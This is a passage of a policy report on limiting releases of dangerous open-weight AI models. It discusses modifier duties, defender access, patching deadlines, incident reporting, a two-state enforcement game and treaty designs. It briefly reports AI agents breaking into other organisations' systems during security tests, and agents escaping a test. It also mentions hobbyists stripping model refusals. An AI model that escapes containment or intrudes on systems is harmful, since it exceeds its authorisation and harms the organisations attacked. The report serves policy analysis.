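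The case for such duties is that a downstream developer can add a dangerous ability or undo the original developer's safety training, which makes rules on the original developer ineffective. The original developer can't foresee every change. Özcan and colleagues point out that users sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it further.

However, downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations and are spread across the world. Many don't know enough about the original model to judge how their changes have affected it. A duty to test every modified model would burden small companies most, and nearly all of them are doing something harmless.

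Governments can instead require the original developer to limit risky modifications, or they can issue guidance and clarify when a modifier is liable for damage. Williams and colleagues conclude that duties on original developers will be necessary. They would also issue guidance now, and later impose narrow duties on modifiers if modifications can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

That order suits a government that hosts the original developer, and the analysis assumes that such rules exist. It suits an importing government much less well, because the person who modified the model may be the only one in the chain that government can reach.

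Choosing which modifiers to cover is difficult. The EU's compute test misses people who only remove a model's refusals, so a rule could instead depend on the purpose or effect of the change. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that makes it an offence to deal in AI models optimised to create child sexual abuse material, however little training that took. A similar rule for cyberattacks could ban publishing a derivative of a listed model after removing its refusals or adding attack skills. It would need an exception for vetted researchers and defenders.

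Such a rule would not apply to DoorDash when it trains a model on its own delivery data, but it would apply to a hobbyist who uploads an "uncensored" version of a dangerous model for others to use. Many such uploaders use pseudonyms, so the hosting site would often have to enforce the rule by removing the file.

### Preparing for models that get through

None of these duties protects a hospital from an attacker who already has the weights. The hospital's safety depends on whether it has fixed the security flaws in its systems before the attack.

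#### Early access for defenders

Mozilla fixed far more Firefox flaws when it used Mythos Preview, which is the best evidence that early access helps defenders. This compares only one organisation before and after, but the change is too large to be ordinary variation. The evidence covers fixes written by a skilled software company and doesn't show how many attacks those fixes prevented.

A developer of an open-weight model can also warn organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights. Zhipu did this before it published GLM-5.3's weights, according to Ding and Anderson. How many organisations it warned, and how many made repairs, is not public. Even so, a short delay before publication is much more useful if the developer uses it to give such warnings.

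The main problem is deciding which defenders get access. A large software company can repair a flaw for millions of users, so it makes sense to give such companies access first. But volunteers maintain some widely used software, and hospitals run old programs that no large company looks after. Foreign governments' defenders may also get access last. The House Homeland Security Committee wants American civilian agencies to have access to advanced American models to find and repair flaws. An importing government would have to negotiate for the same access, and it would do best to agree terms before the next dangerous model appears.

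#### Faster repair

In November 2021 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, began publishing a list of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. Federal civilian agencies must fix each one by a deadline, often two or three weeks away. CISA reported in 2023 that listed flaws were fixed nine days sooner on average than unlisted ones, and 36 days sooner on systems exposed to the internet. Owners might have fixed some of these flaws quickly anyway, so the list probably accounts for only part of the difference.

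Warnings without a deadline have had a smaller effect. In 2023 CISA sent 1,754 warnings to organisations whose internet-connected devices had flaws that ransomware groups use. In 852 cases (49%), the owner repaired the device, protected it in some other way or took it offline. CISA didn't compare the warned organisations with similar ones that received no warning. Roughly half the devices remained exposed, which is a good reason to back warnings with binding deadlines for banks, hospitals and utilities, and with money for those that can't afford the work.

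#### Incident reporting

CISA can list a flaw only after somebody reports that attackers are using it, so the faster repairs are also indirect evidence that incident reporting helps. Without a duty to report, companies choose when to disclose incidents. Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a security test. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after it began selling the model publicly, according to Tech Policy Press. Meta also planned to publish the weights of the next version. A government that learns of such an incident promptly can ask for more tests while the weights are still private.

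The EU's main cybersecurity law already requires important organisations to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident, a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report about a month later. A government could add questions about AI to these reports, especially whether the attacker used a hosted model. A provider that learns of an attack on the first day can close the attacker's account before another attack. If the attacker ran the weights privately, investigators can still warn other likely targets about the method.

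## Getting other governments to enforce the same minimum

The time a hospital has to repair its systems depends on when a dangerous model first appears anywhere in the world, so one country's release rule protects its hospitals only if other countries enforce a similar rule.

### Why one lax state is enough

Published weights can reach every country within hours. If nine governments test models before release and a tenth doesn't, attackers can use whatever the tenth lets through, just as a buyer of dangerous DNA needs only one supplier that doesn't screen orders.

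Few governments would need to enforce the rule at present, because few countries besides the United States and China have the chips and staff to train a frontier model. If each government that hosts a frontier developer has a 90% chance of enforcing a rule, and they decide independently, the chance that all of them enforce it is 81% with two governments, 59% with five and 12% with twenty. The compute needed for any given ability keeps falling, so the number of host countries will probably grow, and an agreement is likely to be easier to reach now than later.

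The leading powers also share an interest in controlling releases. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) notes that these states disagree more about regulating AI than about regulating aviation or nuclear power. But no leading power wants smaller groups to be able to threaten it, for instance with open models.

### A game between two states

Suppose states A and B both host frontier developers, and each can enforce the example rule or relax it. The invented payoffs below are in billions of dollars a year, measured against both states enforcing the rule.

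If only one state relaxes, its developers release sooner and gain $6 billion, while the other state's developers lose $4 billion. If both relax, neither takes customers from the other, and each saves $1 billion in testing costs. In either case a dangerous model gets out, and attacks cost each state $3 billion. A second lax state doesn't add to that cost, because attackers already have a dangerous model.

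| | B enforces | B relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| A enforces | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −7, B: 3 |
| A relaxes | A: 3, B: −7 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A does better by relaxing, whatever B does. If B enforces, A gains $3 billion a year instead of nothing, and if B relaxes, A loses $2 billion instead of $7 billion. B is in the same position, so both relax and each loses $2 billion a year that it would have kept if both had enforced.

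Greater exposure to harm changes this only partly. If attacks cost each state $8 billion, a state that relaxes alone gets −2, so it does better to enforce as long as the other does. But if B relaxes, A gets −12 by enforcing and −7 by relaxing. A should therefore enforce only if it is at least 71% sure that B will. Two governments that both fear the harm can still relax because neither trusts the other to enforce.

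Inspection can provide that confidence. It also helps in the original game, where each state is tempted to cheat. If inspectors catch A within a year and B then relaxes its enforcement too, A gains $3 billion in the first year and loses $2 billion in every later one. By the end of the third year, A is worse off than if it had kept enforcing. If A can hide its cheating for five years, it gains $15 billion.

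Trade penalties directly reduce what a state gains by relaxing its rules. In the original game, a $4 billion penalty imposed by the enforcing state turns the lax state's $3 billion gain into a $1 billion loss. However, two lax states have no reason to penalise each other, so they can stay lax indefinitely. If other countries impose a $6 billion penalty on every lax state, enforcing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does. Countries with large markets can therefore affect the outcome even if they have no frontier developers.

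Governments don't know these figures, so they act on the harm they expect. A government that thinks attackers will mostly hit its rival will keep relaxing its rules for longer than one whose own banks have just been robbed.

### Whether regulation loses the race

Opponents of AI rules often argue that a country that regulates will lose to a rival that doesn't. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this position the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that an extra month of speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk that oversight could bring.

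The game supports this argument, because if the rival is going to relax anyway, a state that enforces alone loses customers and prevents no harm. A lead also helps with defence, because the first country to build a model with new attack abilities can repair its own systems before others have those abilities. Supporters add that democracies should build the most powerful systems before authoritarian governments do, and that safety researchers need to study the newest models. Some also expect early advantages to compound, since even a short lead could become a long one if AI systems speed up AI research.

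Abiri replies that the argument depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects. The first is that a lead lasts. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which of two models gave the better answer, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. This happened even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing capacity as China.

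The second assumption is that rules slow developers down enough to matter. Abiri points out that the median review time for new American drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after reforms that began in 1992, even though the number of approvals rose. He attributes the faster reviews to clear procedures, fixed deadlines and enough staff and money. China regulates its developers too, and Baidu's chatbot waited about six months for a security assessment.

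Finally, the argument assumes that getting ahead quickly makes a country safer overall. Abiri thinks it makes the country less safe, because rivals can steal, download or copy whatever a careless leader builds. He concedes that the sacrifice might be rational if a year's lead brought a decisive benefit, such as secure infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence.

Users' votes on chatbot answers are a poor measure of cyberattack skills, but the lags of three to eight months measured in 2026 support Abiri's view that leads are short. Short leads also support his opponents' case, because a three-month test would use up most of a four-month lead even if it cost little money. His examples from medicine and finance don't answer this objection, since drug companies are not competing with a foreign military.

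The example rule allows a better answer to the race argument because it delays only the public release. The government and vetted defenders can use the model while testers examine it, so the country gives up some early sales but keeps most of its lead in security. The race argument is much stronger against limits on training, which would also hold back the state's own use.

### What governments have agreed so far

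#### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China announced a dialogue on AI, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. According to both governments' statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the two sides will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and set up a communication channel for incidents. The quoted passages don't define an incident or require either government to report one.

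The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the two countries would also use their dialogue to share testing methods. That could help them agree on a common rule, because two governments can't ban the same models until they agree on how to recognise them.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on remote access to chips took effect. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, but no written statement included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. It is unclear whether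 the dialogue's planned November session took place. The two presidents expect to meet again in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

The incident channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, US officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. But nothing announced so far requires either country to test a model or stop a release. VOA reports that Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

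#### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will be based there. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) names China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the members. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) adds Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African members.

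Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency, describes the agreement's aims in general terms, such as keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. It mentions no duty to test models and no inspections. Of the members it names, only China has leading frontier developers, so common rules would add little to what Beijing can already require at home.

The organisation may matter more for access to AI. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi described it as an answer to the call of developing countries. At the conference after the signing, he offered those countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

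#### Cooperation among safety institutes

Government institutes that test AI models started an international network in November 2024. Its first members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, one of Meta's open-weight models, partly to learn how to make their results comparable. In July 2026 the British and American institutes jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3.

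| | Who belongs | What it requires | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | The United States and China | Talks and an incident channel | Nobody |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding states, including China but not the United States | General aims, with no known duty to test models | No known inspections |
| Network of safety institutes | Ten founding members, including the United States but not China | Nothing, since joint tests are voluntary | The institutes test models but don't audit governments |

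The institutes could do much of the technical work for an agreement on releases, since they share tests and have practice comparing results. But their network has no Chinese member, and they have no power to stop a release.

### Three designs for an agreement

#### A narrow ban on releases

Governments could agree to ban publishing the weights of any model with one of a few named abilities, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks unaided. Each government would put its own developers' models through an agreed test, block the release of weights for those that failed, and punish any developer that published them anyway. Developers could still train such models, use them privately and offer hosted access to them.

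The ban would affect few models, so a state would gain little by ignoring it. If a state that relaxed alone gained $2 billion in the original game instead of $6 billion, it would end up at −1 and would do better to enforce as long as its rival did. Other states could also detect a breach without inspectors by downloading the weights and running the test themselves, a check the Biological Weapons Convention lacks. China's draft export controls prohibit exporting some malicious-code technology, so Beijing might accept a similar ban.

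But a state that discovers a breach this way can't undo it. To prevent one, governments would have to share test results before release, which could reveal what their best models can do. The ban also wouldn't stop people from stealing weights or armies from using dangerous models in private.

#### Certification of states

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify governments, not companies. To qualify, a government would have to license large training runs, the companies behind them and large data centres. The organisation would check both the law and its enforcement. As an illustration, they suggest requiring licences for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips and for models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

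Certified states would refuse imports from uncertified states if those states' AI had gone into the products, and would stop selling them advanced chips and other inputs. Aviation works similarly. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results, and American regulators can bar the airlines of a country that falls short.

States usually prefer that other states impose penalties, because penalties also hurt the country that imposes them. Trager and colleagues would therefore make applying the trade limits a condition of certification, so a state that stopped applying them would risk losing its own certificate. In the game, a similar penalty from other countries made enforcement the best choice. The threat of trade limits could also put pressure on the home government of a laboratory that earns nothing abroad, because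 the country could lose other exports.

Some evidence suggests that trade penalties help. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and others, which found that treaties had mostly failed to achieve their aims but those with a trade component did much better. However, states may attach trade terms mainly to treaties they already intend to keep.

The paper acknowledges that if a few key markets left, many others could follow. The United States and China are each large enough to cause this, and either could refuse to join at all. The import limits would also be hard to enforce. Officials can stop an aircraft when it lands, but model weights don't have to pass through a checkpoint, and a customs officer can't tell whether an uncertified model helped design a shirt.

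Governments would also have to agree on which models to regulate. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that the twenty jurisdictions cover much the same subjects but define them differently. Of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI, fifteen use a written description or name the kind of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea combine a property of the model itself with a numerical threshold.

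#### A treaty with verified limits on training

A treaty could forbid training runs above a certain size, or allow them only under agreed safeguards. It would apply before a dangerous model existed, so thieves would have less to steal. It could also cover military models, which the other two designs leave out.

Verification would be much harder than for a release ban. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) distinguishes a domestic regulator's needs from a treaty inspector's. A regulator can order a company to open its records and punish it for lying. An inspector has to consider that the host government may be helping the company hide something, and that government will also want to protect its own secrets from the inspector. The paper cites Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Existing chip controls could provide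 sales records for a first inventory.

Even a complete inventory of chips would not show what each one was doing. A state could spread its training over many sites, or improve an existing model through further training, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3. In the game, a state does best by cheating in secret, so a treaty of this kind needs the strongest inspections. States would also have to give up the most under such a treaty, since each would have to slow its own armed forces and trust its rival to do the same.

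| Design | How other states detect a breach | Main penalty | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow release ban | They download the weights and test them | Other states stop holding back their own developers | The weights are already public |
| Certification | Auditors examine each government's law and enforcement | Loss of trade and chips | It needs the largest markets to join |
| Verified training limits | Inspectors compare chip records with the use of data centres | Whatever the treaty sets | States can hide or disperse training |

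The narrow ban is the most realistic first step, because two governments could start it without foreign inspectors or a new organisation. Its penalty is weak, though, because if one state's developer publishes a forbidden model, the other state can respond by relaxing its own ban, which adds to the damage. Import limits by other countries would be a better response, so parts of the certification scheme would be useful even without the rest.

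### What importing countries would give up

Most countries have no frontier developer and rely on models from abroad. Each design would have drawbacks for them, but they would probably have little say in negotiations between the United States and China.

Under the narrow ban, they would lose free access to the weights of the few models that failed the test. This would hardly affect a small company that uses a model to sort invoices. But a national cyber agency or a software company that wanted to run the most capable model on its own servers would have to use hosted access instead, which a foreign government could cut off, as the United States did in June 2026.

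A broader restriction would cost users far more. Some American models cost 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. At that extreme, a hospital that spends $10,000 a year on a hosted Chinese open model would pay $300,000 for the same amount of use of an American one. Limits on training could also delay better free models, although the most advanced countries would then pull ahead more slowly too.

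Certification would require a regulator that many poor countries can't afford. Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could monitor companies directly for any government that asked, which would keep the cost low. Exporters would still face a risk if their suppliers used an uncertified model. If the United States and China backed rival certification schemes, a country might have to choose between using Chinese models and selling to American customers.

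Importing countries also have a lot to gain from a common minimum, because it would give their hospitals and utilities more time to install repairs. Their governments could still reasonably ask for something in return for accepting restrictions:

- Access for their own defenders while a model is under test.
- Notice before anyone cuts off hosted access.
- Continued open release of models that pass the test.
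- Seats on the body that sets the test. Trager and colleagues would give the most advanced AI states more influence but keep a voice for the others.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which states that renounce nuclear weapons are entitled to share in peaceful nuclear technology. Trager and colleagues warn that some states may have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn technological secrets, so AI developers would want to limit what board members could see.

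A small importer acting alone has little power to insist on such terms. A group of importers that together provided a fifth of a developer's revenue would have about as much commercial leverage as the European Union has in the worked example on compliance costs. The group could make entry to its markets depend on both the safety test and access for its defenders. To influence laboratories that give their weights away, it would have to pressure their home governments instead.
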